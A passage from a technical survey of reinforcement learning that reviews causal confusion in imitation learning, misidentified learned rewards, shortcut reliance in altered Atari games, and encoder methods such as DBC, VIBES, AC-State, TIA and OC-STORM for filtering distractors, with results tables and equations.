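Agents that imitate recorded behavior are especially prone to this problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) found that giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse. In the paper's best-known example, recounted in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that learns to copy the driver and can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, because the light looks like a cause of braking in the recordings when it is actually an effect.

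Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes for 50 of them in a row, and the dashboard light comes on and goes off one frame late. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver in 99.8 percent of frames, missing only the first frame of braking and the one just after the last. On the road, this policy never starts braking, because the light stays off until the car brakes. Without the dashboard in its input, a policy would have had to learn to brake for pedestrians and red lights.

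*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the same case in terms of a hidden common cause. A hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. An imitator that does not identify the hazard detects only that the light and the braking occur together. The problem is also called latching, because the policy latches on to its own recent history.

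An agent that learns from reward would soon discover that waiting for the light leads to crashes. Its own actions break the correlation, which cannot happen in a fixed set of recordings. De Haan and colleagues propose letting the imitator act in the environment, or asking the expert what to do in chosen situations, to find out which inputs are real causes. But acting helps only if the agent's actions can break the correlation. In Pong, the opponent follows the ball whatever the agent does, so the correlation remained after millions of frames of practice.

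Recent robot policies have related problems. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) collects examples from earlier work:

- A driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.
- A policy that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action.
- Distractors in recorded demonstrations mislead robot arms that learn from images.
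- General-purpose robot policies tie their movements to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

Models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements also react little when someone changes the wording of the instruction. One explanation is that an image supplies far more input than a short sentence, so the model comes to depend on the image during training. If every recording of a kitchen scene shows the robot picking up the cup, the model can predict the movement from the scene without using the instruction.

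According to the same paper, researchers have so far needed a separate fix for each of these cases, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another. Asking an expert for corrections while the policy runs is a more general remedy, but it takes a lot of the expert's time. Researchers also disagree about whether the failures come from confusion about causes or from the policy's own errors, which lead it into situations that the recordings do not cover. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, because a policy that relies on the wrong cue soon reaches unfamiliar situations.

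### A learned reward that favors spinning

So far the reward itself has been correct. When people cannot write down a reward, they can instead compare pairs of attempts, and a network learns a reward that explains their choices. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied what happens when that network picks up the wrong features. They used the standard model of such choices, in which the probability that a person prefers attempt $B$ to attempt $A$ is

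$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where $r$ is the total reward of an attempt. If $B$ earns 2 more than $A$, for instance, the probability is 88 percent. Training adjusts the learned reward until these probabilities match the recorded choices.

The researchers tested three simulated tasks: moving a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated 52,326 comparisons per task from a known true reward, so they could check the results against it. They then trained one agent on the reward learned from these comparisons and another on the true reward.

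| Task | Comparisons the learned reward got right | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

*Comparisons are from a separate test set, and success rates are averages over three runs. From Tien and colleagues, rounded.*

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Spinning earned about 45 under the learned reward, compared with 3 for an agent that reached the target properly, so the reinforcement learning had worked as intended and the learned reward was at fault. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and how much effort the arm used. But in the training data, joint speed happened to correlate slightly with high reward, and the network had given speed a small positive weight.

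Even a small weight on an irrelevant feature can have a large effect. Suppose the learned reward at each step is minus the distance to the target plus 0.01 times the speed. If speeds in the training data run from 0 to 10, speed changes the reward by at most 0.1 and rarely affects which of two attempts gets the higher reward, so accuracy on the test set stays high. But an agent that trains on this reward can reach a speed of 1,000, which adds 10 to the reward at each step regardless of where the target is.

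Tien and colleagues then removed features that were irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds. The reaching agent improved drastically, and it did worse the more of these distractors remained. The agent actively sought out states in which the distractor had an extreme value, which is a different kind of harm from the error that useless inputs cause by adding noise.

Removing distractors did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was relevant to the task. Almost all attempts in the data approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth. A spoon behind the person's head has a negative distance, so the learned reward rated it even higher than a spoon at the mouth. For scratching, the researchers removed the distractors, added data and enlarged the network, but the agent improved only when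 they supplied a feature indicating whether a scratch had taken place.

Leaving out relevant features was just as damaging. When the reward network could not observe the food, the feeding agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97 percent to 4 percent. An agent trained on the true reward with the same restricted observations still succeeded 99 percent of the time, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

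Higher test accuracy did not guarantee a better agent. Some learned rewards with 99.5 percent accuracy led to worse behavior than others with 98.5 percent. One possible fix is to penalize the agent for straying from the training data, but this made performance worse in a preliminary test because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty as well.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the same problem with a simpler task, in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If every good attempt goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, and a learned reward may favor standing still anywhere. Like the engine flame in the invented shooting game, the ripples respond to the agent's actions but do not affect the true reward.

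### Games that become easier for people but not for agents

The lazy-enemy test belongs to a larger collection of altered Atari games. The first version, *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations on 16 games, and by 2025 there were more than 224 on 33 games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues used the collection to test whether agents fail even when a game becomes simpler. A drop in score on a simpler game suggests that the agent had learned something other than the intended skill, since greater difficulty cannot explain the drop.

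The researchers recruited about 130 people to confirm that the changes made games easier. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. The altered version always came last, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

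Agents trained on 200 million frames of the original games did much worse. IMPALA, the most robust pixel-based algorithm, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the others lost more.

| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing: player's character turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
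| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

*Scores on the original and altered game for a selection of changes, from Blüml, Tatai and colleagues.*

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The Pong result supports this well, and so does DQN's collapse in Space Invaders, where people might not notice that the shields have moved. Some of the other drops in performance have different explanations. In Boxing, the agents may no longer recognize their own character. That would be a failure of perception and need not involve a false cue for reward.

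In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to a captive joey, but the SCoBots paper reports that punching monkeys earns more points. An agent that has learned to punch monkeys has nothing to do once they are gone. The monkeys were a real source of reward, so they were not a spurious feature. The game's reward favored behavior that its designers did not intend.

Agents with object-based inputs were almost unaffected by color changes, but most still failed when the rules or object behavior changed. SCoBots did best, losing less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 games. In Pong, IMPALA lost almost nothing, but it was also the weakest of the three players in the normal game. The researchers attribute its robustness to how it collects data and updates its policy. Its network was also more complex than DQN's, and the results of Song and colleagues suggest that this alone could affect robustness.

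### Finding out what an agent relies on

Researchers commonly inspect an agent with a saliency map, which colors the parts of the screen that most affect its output. In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues made such maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the policy changed. To test the method, they gave one agent Atari frames with added "hint pixels" that revealed the action a strong player would choose, and gave a second agent frames with random values in those pixels. The first agent's map highlighted the hint pixels, exposing the shortcut the researchers had planted.

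The maps were less helpful in Pong. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a person would expect of a sensible player. They correctly showed that the agent responded to the opponent, but could not show whether it used the opponent's position to aim or to guess where the ball was. In the calculation with two readings, a map would color both the ball and the opponent because both have some weight. MOREL's masks have a similar limitation.

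In 2019, Atrey, Clary and Jensen argued that explanations based on saliency maps are often subjective and impossible to falsify. They tested such explanations by changing Atari games, and concluded that the maps are better for suggesting hypotheses than for explaining behavior. Researchers in the Sonic study used a map this way. It drew their attention to the scoreboard, and they then trained some agents with only the scoreboard visible and others with it blacked out.

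Altering an object gives stronger evidence because it tests a prediction that could fail. If the agent finds the ball by watching the opponent, it should miss the ball when the opponent stops, whereas an agent that watches the ball itself should be mostly unaffected.

Such tests need controls because an invisible opponent or a black rectangle produces images the agent has never seen, and it may play badly just because they are unfamiliar. The lazy-enemy test largely avoids this problem, since each frame looks like one from a normal game and only the sequence is unusual. One control is to alter something of similar size that should not matter. If that hurts the agent's play as much, the agent is reacting to the unfamiliar image rather than to the particular object.

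A game score reflects both the agent's reaction to the change and the change's other effects, including lost chances to score, as in Kangaroo. Comparing the agent's actions on the same frames, with and without the change, isolates the reaction. In Pong, for example, one could freeze the game as the ball approaches, move only the opponent's paddle, and check whether the agent still moves toward the ball.

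## Keeping only what predicts reward or responds to actions

Many methods try to train the encoder, the network that turns each image into the numbers the policy uses, to leave out irrelevant details. To decide what the encoder should keep, most use the agent's rewards, the effects of its actions, or both. Rewards provide little information until the agent starts to score, and actions provide none about enemies that the agent can't influence. Policy-Shaped Prediction instead uses the policy's sensitivity to each pixel, and MaskLAM uses a box that a person draws around the agent.

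### Distances based on future reward

A bisimulation groups states only if they match exactly, which hardly ever happens when positions and speeds can take any value. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, therefore used a distance in place of groups. Their starting point was an existing definition, the bisimulation metric:

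$$d(s_i, s_j) = \max_a \Big[(1-c)\,\lvert R(s_i,a) - R(s_j,a)\rvert + c\,W\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_j,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. $W$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, using $d$ itself as the distance between states. Two states in the same bisimulation group are at distance zero.

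Finding the largest difference over all actions is impractical when the input is an image. Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), the method Zhang and colleagues propose, compares only the actions the agent took. It draws pairs of images from the agent's experience and trains the encoder to reduce

$$J = \Big(\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert_1 - \lvert r_i - r_j\rvert - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid z_i,a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot\mid z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

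where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the encoded images, $\hat P$ is a learned model that predicts the next encoding, and $W_2$ is a version of $W$ that is easy to compute. Suppose two frames differ only in their light beams. The same actions then earn the same rewards, so the encoder should learn to give both frames the same numbers. If the only difference is that one frame leads to an extra point three steps later, their encodings should be $0.99^3 \approx 0.97$ apart when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

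Zhang and colleagues proved that merging states within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other changes the optimal value by at most $2\epsilon / \big((1-\gamma)(1-c)\big)$. The bound is loose for tasks that require planning far ahead. If $\gamma$ and $c$ are both 0.99 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the bound is 200, although no value can exceed 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The metric DBC learns also differs from the exact metric in that it is tied to the agent's own policy. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exact metric always ignores exogenous noise, but a policy-dependent metric is guaranteed to do so only if the policy ignores the noise too. If the agent happens to steer left whenever the beams brighten, bright and dim frames lead to different rewards, so the metric treats them as different.

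In the original tests on simulated control tasks, a method that reconstructs images generally did best against plain backgrounds, but DBC did substantially better when natural videos played behind the robot. A DBC encoder trained with moving circles in the background also worked with natural videos. On a simulated highway with 20 other vehicles, DBC's car traveled 179 meters on average, compared with 123 for a SAC agent learning directly from pixels and 107 for DeepMDP, a simpler method that trains the encoder to predict the reward and its own next output. The highway results come from three runs per method.

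This kind of encoder is specific to the rewards it was trained on. The encoder DBC learned for walking also worked for standing and running, which depend on the same quantities. Zhang and colleagues expect it would not work for picking up objects, because objects don't affect the reward for walking.

### What VIBES adds

VIBES, the 2026 world model by Freed and colleagues, also uses bisimulation but does not measure distances. It trains the encoder to produce a latent state $z_t$ that is good enough for two predictions, the current reward and the next latent state. The objective, which training increases, is

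$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})}{q(z_t \mid z_{<t}, o_{<t}, a_{<t})} + \log p(r_t \mid z_t, a_t)\right]$$

The last term, the reward term, is high when the latent state and action predict the reward well. The fraction, the dynamics term, compares two predictions of the next latent state. The dynamics model $p$ uses only the previous latent state and action, while a second network $q$, the adversary, uses all earlier images, latent states and actions. If the adversary predicts better, the previous latent state is missing information that helps predict the next one.

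Suppose an enemy crosses the screen at a steady speed, and the latent state records its column but not its direction. The reward term already requires the column, because a shot scores only when the enemy is overhead. The dynamics model can assign the enemy's next column a probability of only 50 percent. The adversary can infer the direction from earlier frames, so it assigns that column a probability of almost 100 percent. The dynamics term is then $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, and the encoder can increase it to zero by recording the direction as well.

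The adversary trains alongside the rest of the model, with a higher learning rate so that it stays close to the best possible predictor. Freed and colleagues proved that the objective equals $C - \Delta - M$, where $C$ is a constant that depends only on the environment and the data. $\Delta$ is the information in the history about the reward and the next latent state that the current latent state lacks, and $M$ is the prediction error of the learned models. If $\Delta$ and $M$ can both reach zero, the best encoder groups histories into a bisimulation.

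That does not mean it discards distractors, because an encoder that keeps the entire history, beams included, also has a $\Delta$ of zero. Freed and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the pressure to discard comes from a bottleneck, which their theory does not cover. The encoder outputs a vector of length one, and the method adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each component. The noise makes nearby vectors hard to tell apart, so the latent state can hold only limited information, and encoding the beams leaves less room for the enemies. The noise also keeps $\Delta$ from reaching exactly zero, so the bisimulation result describes an ideal case.

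The evidence that VIBES discards backgrounds is therefore experimental. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, the researchers looked for images with similar latent states and found that they had different backgrounds but showed the arm in the same position relative to the target. Some showed the arm and target rotated together about the center, which doesn't change the best action. So the encoder had also discarded the absolute angle, even though it is part of the simulator's state.

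The adversary helps more on some tasks than on others. Without it, the average score on the Distracting Control Suite fell from 701 to 606. Removing it made no significant difference when a robot arm had to lift a cube, but when the arm had to turn a faucet, two of six runs without it failed to learn. Freed and colleagues argue that the adversary matters least when the images reveal everything relevant and the task is deterministic, because the adversary's part of the objective is then constant.

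VIBES was also tested without images, on a simulated snake robot with 100 links that must bring its nose to a target. The agent receives 401 measurements and controls the body through four parameters of a wave. Over four runs, VIBES learned faster and scored higher than DreamerV3, which improved only late in training. It also beat a version of itself that reconstructs its input. The results show that VIBES works with long lists of measurements, but the task has no added distractors, so it does not directly test filtering.

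### Working out what the agent controls

A multi-step inverse model doesn't need rewards. It learns to predict an action from the situation before it and the situation some steps later, so the encoder keeps whatever the action affected. AC-State, the method in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, reduces

$$L = -\log P\big(a_t \mid f(o_t), f(o_{t+k}), k\big)$$

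where $f$ is the encoder and $k$ varies from 1 up to a chosen limit. Among the encoders that predict equally well, AC-State looks for the one with the fewest distinct outputs. A distractor that is independent of the agent's actions doesn't improve the prediction, so the best encoder leaves it out.

A corridor of nine positions, labelled A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C from left to right, shows why predicting actions over one step is not enough. A move from A to B, B to C or C to A must be to the right, and the reverse changes must be to the left. Staying at A means pushing against the left wall, and staying at C means pushing against the right wall. Three labels are therefore enough to predict the action at each step, so an encoder that uses as few outputs as possible merges positions at opposite ends of the corridor. Over three steps, however, an agent that goes from the middle A to the left-hand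 A must have started by moving left, and one that reaches the right-hand A must have started by moving right. Predicting that first action therefore requires different labels for the two ends.

The researchers saw this error with a real robot arm that moved between nine positions. A one-step inverse model treated three of the positions as the same, while AC-State recovered all nine from 14,000 images. A television, flashing lights and people moving nearby were also in view. When the researchers trained a network to redraw the scene from AC-State's output, the arm appeared in the right place and the television was blank.

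In one simulated test, the screen showed nine mazes, each with its own moving agent, and the encoder received the actions of only one agent. After 3,000 samples, it had recovered that agent's position almost perfectly and ignored the eight distractors. It could not have identified the right agent by appearance or motion alone, because all nine looked alike and moved at random.

The guarantee requires a finite number of controllable states, actions with deterministic effects, and the ability to get from any controllable state to any other, so it doesn't cover a robot that can become permanently stuck. The policy that collects the data must also ignore the distractors.

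*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* found an error in the original proof. The proof assumed that predicting over $D$ steps was enough, where $D$ is the length of the longest shortest path between any two controllable states. The method may need up to about $2D^2 + D$ steps, or 210 when $D$ is 10. No horizon may be long enough if, for example, the agent can return to a state only after an even number of steps. The paper solves this by also training the encoder to predict its own next output, which is also the main idea of DeepMDP. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) raises the related practical concern that a horizon chosen in advance may leave out useful information about control.

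These methods also have trouble with backgrounds that respond to actions, as in the Reafferent Control tests, because such backgrounds help to predict the action. *CF-JEPA* acknowledges that its method, which keeps only the controllable part of the scene, can't represent uncontrollable things that interfere with the task, such as an object that hides part of it from view.

### A second robot in the background

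InfoPower, which Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Information Prioritization through Empowerment in Visual Model-Based RL*, introduced, combines both signals. It uses *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions affect what happens next:

$$I(A_{t-1}; Z_t \mid Z_{t-1}) = H(A_{t-1} \mid Z_{t-1}) - H(A_{t-1} \mid Z_t, Z_{t-1})$$

$H$ stands for uncertainty. When an agent chooses among four actions with equal probability, empowerment is 2 bits if two successive latent states always reveal the chosen action, and zero if they reveal nothing about it.

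Empowerment alone would favor only what the agent controls, so InfoPower also requires the latent state to predict the reward and to be predictable from the previous state and action. These requirements take priority over recording as much of the image as possible, so a small enough latent state has little room left for distractors.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested InfoPower on simulated robots with videos playing behind them. Some of the videos showed a similar robot, so the agent had to tell which moving body was its own. Over four runs, InfoPower earned up to 20 percent more reward after a million steps than earlier methods, including Dreamer and DBC. The main results mix the robot videos with ordinary ones, so they don't show how much the second body added to the difficulty.

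### Giving the distractors their own model

Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), which Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, proposed, keeps Dreamer's reconstruction loss but divides the work between a task model and a distractor model. Each draws its own version of the image, and a learned mask $M_t$ combines them:

$$\hat o_t = M_t \odot \hat o_t^{+} + (1 - M_t) \odot \hat o_t^{-}$$

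The image marked with a plus comes from the task model, which also has to predict the reward. Training penalizes the distractor model whenever a separate network can predict the reward from the distractor model's latent state, to discourage it from holding any information about the reward. The policy uses only the task model.

The two models are hard to balance. If the distractor model captures nothing, the task model has to reconstruct the whole image and the method is equivalent to Dreamer. To prevent this, Fu and colleagues also train the distractor model to reconstruct the whole image alone. If this objective is weighted too heavily, the distractor model takes over the reconstruction and the task model lacks the information it needs. On the simulated robots, they had to choose the weights separately for different tasks.

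One set of weights worked for all six Atari games tested. TIA learned much better than DreamerV2 in Demon Attack, Robotank and Yars' Revenge. The games were chosen from those on which earlier world models did badly, so the gains may not be typical. In Robotank, the task model kept the crosshair and the radar display and left out background textures. The player needs the radar to track enemies, but a filter that kept only physical objects would have removed it because it is a display element, like the oxygen bar in Seaquest.

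Denoised MDPs sort information by whether the agent can control it and whether it relates to reward, using the four categories of the curtain example. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), which introduced a competing world model called HRSSM, Denoised MDPs can distinguish relevant from irrelevant information, but their results with distractors were only moderate and varied a lot.

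*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) keeps all four categories by reorganizing a pretrained world model's encoding of each frame into separate groups of numbers. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and the model predicts reward from the two reward-relevant groups. Uncontrollable enemies therefore belong to the group that helps predict reward but doesn't receive the action. On clean tasks, CausalDreamer scored 14 percent higher than the original world model, but still only 0.199 on a normalized scale. Changing the background mainly affected the reward-irrelevant groups. The original encoder stays fixed, so CausalDreamer can't recover a small object that this encoder failed to record.

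### The filters in the shooting game

The invented shooting game, with one item in each of the four categories, shows how these methods differ. At each step, the player can move left, move right or fire.

| Filter | Ship | Enemies | Engine flame | Light beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBC and VIBES | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Drops |
| Multi-step inverse model | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Drops |
| InfoPower | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Drops |
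| TIA | Keeps | Keeps | May keep | Drops |
| Denoised MDPs | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Drops |

*Illustrative: what each filter should do if training works perfectly, the agent scores often and the latent state has no room to spare.*

The inverse model drops the enemies because their positions carry no information about the player's actions. It keeps the flame, which helps identify those actions. For example, if the ship is in the same column as it was two steps ago, the player either fired twice or moved away and back. A lit flame means the ship has just moved, so the earlier action was also a move.

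TIA may also keep the flame because it carries information about reward. A lit flame means that the ship has just moved rather than fired, so the last action didn't score. The distractor model must not hold information about reward, which pushes the flame into the task model. VIBES predicts the reward from the action and the situation before it, so the flame adds no further information.

Denoised MDPs keep the enemies because the reward in this game is not a sum of separate rewards for the ship and the enemies.

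Rakelly and colleagues confirmed the inverse model's weakness in Catcher tests, when a model trained with an inverse objective stopped tracking the falling fruit. On Reacher, VIBES scored 930, and the best of the other methods Freed and colleagues compared it with scored 598. They suggest that many methods similarly emphasize what the agent controls and neglect the target, which the arm's actions don't move. This can't be the whole explanation, because DBC also learns from reward and scored only 89.

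### When rewards are rare

Before the agent scores, filters that rely on reward have little information to use, because a bisimulation puts all states in one group. DBC can reduce its loss to zero by encoding all images identically, because the distances, the reward differences and the differences between predictions are then all zero. The same encoder also satisfies both terms of VIBES. But the agent may need to notice the enemies to score for the first time.

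TIA has the opposite problem. Its reconstruction loss still makes the two models record the image, but nothing prevents the enemies from ending up in the distractor model. Fu and colleagues recommend starting with a strong penalty on reward information in the distractor model, then gradually increasing that model's share of the reconstruction. They expect performance to drop when rewards are very sparse, but did not test this.

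Methods that use actions can start learning right away. In one version of the maze test, a third of all actions sent the agent back to the start. An agent acting at random reached no more than a quarter of the maze in 25,000 steps. A second agent used AC-State's encoding to plan routes to places it had rarely visited, and it explored the whole maze in the same number of steps.

InfoPower uses empowerment to guide the policy as well as the encoder. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues removed it from the policy's objective, performance dropped most in the first 200,000 steps and on tasks with sparse rewards. The encoder still used empowerment in this test, so the result shows that empowerment helps exploration but not whether it helps the encoder filter out irrelevant information.

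Even frequent rewards may not cover everything an agent will need later. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) argues that bisimulation suits a single known reward better than pretraining, when the future task is unknown. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that VIBES must learn a new representation when the reward changes.

### Do elaborate filters beat simpler methods?

Luo and colleagues compared five methods that learn distances based on reward, including DBC, with ordinary SAC and DeepMDP. They used 20 control tasks with measurements as input and 14 with images, and varied the type and amount of noise, for a total of 370 combinations. To measure filtering directly, they defined a denoising factor:

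$$\text{DF} = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{random}} + D_{\text{same}}}$$

$D_{\text{same}}$ is the average distance between encodings of the same state with different noise, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the average distance between encodings of two randomly chosen observations. If these distances are 1 and 4, the factor is 0.6, while a perfect filter scores 1.

DBC did worst overall. A method called RAP was best on most image tasks, and another called SimSR was best on most tasks with measurements, but SAC and DeepMDP were competitive on both. The gray videos that most earlier studies put in the background were hardly more difficult for SAC and DeepMDP than a plain background, so good scores in those studies are weak evidence that a method filters out distractions. Colored videos that the agents had not seen in training were considerably harder.

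Adding layer normalization, a small change to the network, often mattered more than the choice of method. Layer normalization rescales a network's internal values to a standard average and spread. Luo and colleagues added it to the encoders for six of the tasks with measurements.

| Method | Without layer normalization | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
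| DBC | 226 | 312 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |

*Averages over six tasks, calculated from the scores Luo and colleagues report for each. Two other methods are not shown.*

With this change, DeepMDP performed as well as SimSR, which already had a form of normalization. SimSR also trains its encoder to predict its own next output, and removing that part made its performance much worse. The researchers then trained separate encoders on the distance loss alone. These filtered out some noise, but less than encoders that predicted their own next output. Combining the two losses generally brought no further improvement.

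The noise in these six tasks was random and independent at each step, which probably favors DeepMDP. Encoding such noise makes the encoder's next output harder to predict, which increases the loss. A video or a duck on a steady course is more predictable, so encoding it adds less to the loss. But DeepMDP also did well with video backgrounds, so the unpredictability of the noise can't fully explain its success.

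Image augmentation, which is simpler still, trains the agent on altered copies of each image, such as random crops, so that it learns to ignore the changes. A person has to choose changes that don't matter for the task. Changing colors would be a mistake, for example, if color distinguished enemies from friends. Freed and colleagues' comparison on the Distracting Control Suite includes several methods that use augmentation.

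| Method | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DBC | Distances based on reward | 68 |
| QT-Opt with DrQ | Augmentation | 265 |
| QT-Opt with RAD | Augmentation | 343 |
| CURL | Matching two crops of the same image | 391 |
| CoRe | World model that matches images without redrawing them | 586 |
| HRSSM | World model that uses bisimulation | 599 |
| VIBES without the adversary | Predicting reward and the next latent state | 606 |
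| VIBES | The same, with the adversary | 701 |

*Averages over six tasks after 500,000 steps, from Freed and colleagues. The scores for QT-Opt, CURL and CoRe come from papers published in 2021.*

Augmentation alone did much better than DBC but much worse than the best world models. Cropping helps with small shifts of the camera, but both crops of an image still show the same background, so CURL's encoder can match the crops by their background without encoding the robot.

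CoRe, HRSSM and VIBES without its adversary perform too similarly on this benchmark to rank, so five years of work on filters had brought little measurable progress on it before the full version of VIBES. Much of VIBES's advantage also seems to come from its simpler parts. Without the adversary, it still predicts the reward and the next latent state, as DeepMDP does.

Older filters look even weaker on the cube-lifting task, where photographs of real rooms fill the background. TIA scored 274 and Denoised MDPs scored 155, while the smaller of two DreamerV3 models, with no filter and a twentieth of TIA's parameters, scored 435. The larger DreamerV3 model, with about three times as many parameters as VIBES, scored 607. VIBES scored 562, which is not significantly different. The results for TIA and Denoised MDPs come from the 2024 HRSSM study and are based on three runs each. Both methods build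 on earlier versions of Dreamer, so their low scores may reflect the older world model more than any fault in the filters.

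## Choosing which objects the agent is shown

The encoders in the previous section learn from experience what to keep. A designer can instead choose which objects the agent is shown. Including a useless object may slow learning or give the agent a false cue, but leaving out an important one is often worse, because the agent cannot learn to use information it never receives.

### Adding objects to the image

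In the Atari game Frostbite, the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo while avoiding dangerous animals, and can eat fish for bonus points. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) proposed the game as a challenge for AI. DQN had matched or beaten people on 29 of 49 Atari games but had particular trouble with Frostbite, which requires planning ahead.

In *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Lake (2020) tested Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on Frostbite. They gave it eight masks for each frame, one for each kind of object. Hand-written rules could produce these masks because each kind of object in the game has its own colors and part of the screen. They ran each version of the agent ten times.

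| Input | After 1 day | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 2,443 | 9,748 |
| Screen and eight masks | 2,352 | 14,277 |
| Eight masks only | 2,428 | 14,698 |
| Screen and one mask for all moving objects | 4,426 | 13,169 |

*Average scores, where a day is 24 hours of play at human speed. From Davidson and Lake.*

The masks raised the final score by a third to a half. A larger network without masks did no better than the original, so the extra connections the masks require do not explain the gain. Davidson and Lake conclude that separating the kinds of object helps more than combining them in one mask, but the standard errors after seven days are between 1,200 and 2,000 points, too large to rank the three versions with masks. The eight masks also gave no advantage on the first day.

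To find out which objects mattered, the researchers blanked one of the trained agents' input masks at a time. Scores collapsed when the blanked mask showed the player's character, the land, the ice floes or the igloo, but fell much less when it showed the dangerous animals. Scores fell about as much for agents that also received the screen as for those that received only masks, so the agents with the screen had not learned to use it as a backup.

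Blanking the fish raised the median score of the agents that had only masks. Eating fish earns points, so they are not distractors, but Davidson and Lake suggest that chasing them kept the agents from finishing the igloo, which is worth more in the long run. The test blanked the fish only for agents that were already trained, so it does not show that an agent would learn better if it were never shown the fish.

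Few games allow such simple color rules. *Objects Matter* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) introduces OC-STORM, a method in which a person outlines the key objects in six frames of each game. Cutie, an existing model for tracking objects in video, then follows them and represents each one as 2,048 numbers. A world model called STORM receives these numbers along with a small image of the whole screen, and the policy trains inside the world model.

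The original STORM learns by reconstructing images. On the action game Hollow Knight, its reconstructions kept the lighting, smoke and health display but left out the fighters. OC-STORM also has to reconstruct a description of each object, so a fighter's influence on training no longer depends only on how many pixels it covers.

OC-STORM beat STORM on 18 of 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game. Zhang and colleagues divided the games by whether objects contain all the information a player needs.

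| Games | OC-STORM | STORM, published scores | STORM, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 where objects are enough | 143% | 117% | 127% |
| 11 where they are not | 124% | 130% | 98% |

*Average scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is human play. The averages for the rerun are calculated from the scores Zhang and colleagues report for each game.*

They conclude that objects help in the first group and make little difference in the second. The STORM averages in their comparison match its originally published scores, but they also reran STORM with the same settings as OC-STORM, which is a fairer baseline. Against the rerun, the gain in the first group shrinks and a gain appears in the second. That second gain comes entirely from one game, Krull. Without it, the two methods average 60 and 61 percent, so the conclusion about the second group holds up.

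In Hollow Knight, OC-STORM raised the win rate against one boss from 5 to 48 percent and against another from 67 to 100 percent, but lowered it against a third. These results come from three runs per boss.

The agent may find things in the image that the person did not outline, but it can also miss them. The tunnels in the ground are critical in Gopher, and Zhang and colleagues could not easily describe them as objects. OC-STORM scored 4,457 in Gopher, while the rerun of STORM scored 5,307. Even with the image, the reconstruction loss may give too little weight to small details of a tunnel.

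Cutie can also confuse identical objects or lose track of an object. When it loses one, it normally searches the whole screen and produces unpredictable numbers. The researchers replaced these numbers with zeros so that the world model could learn to recognize when an object is missing.

### Removing everything except the objects

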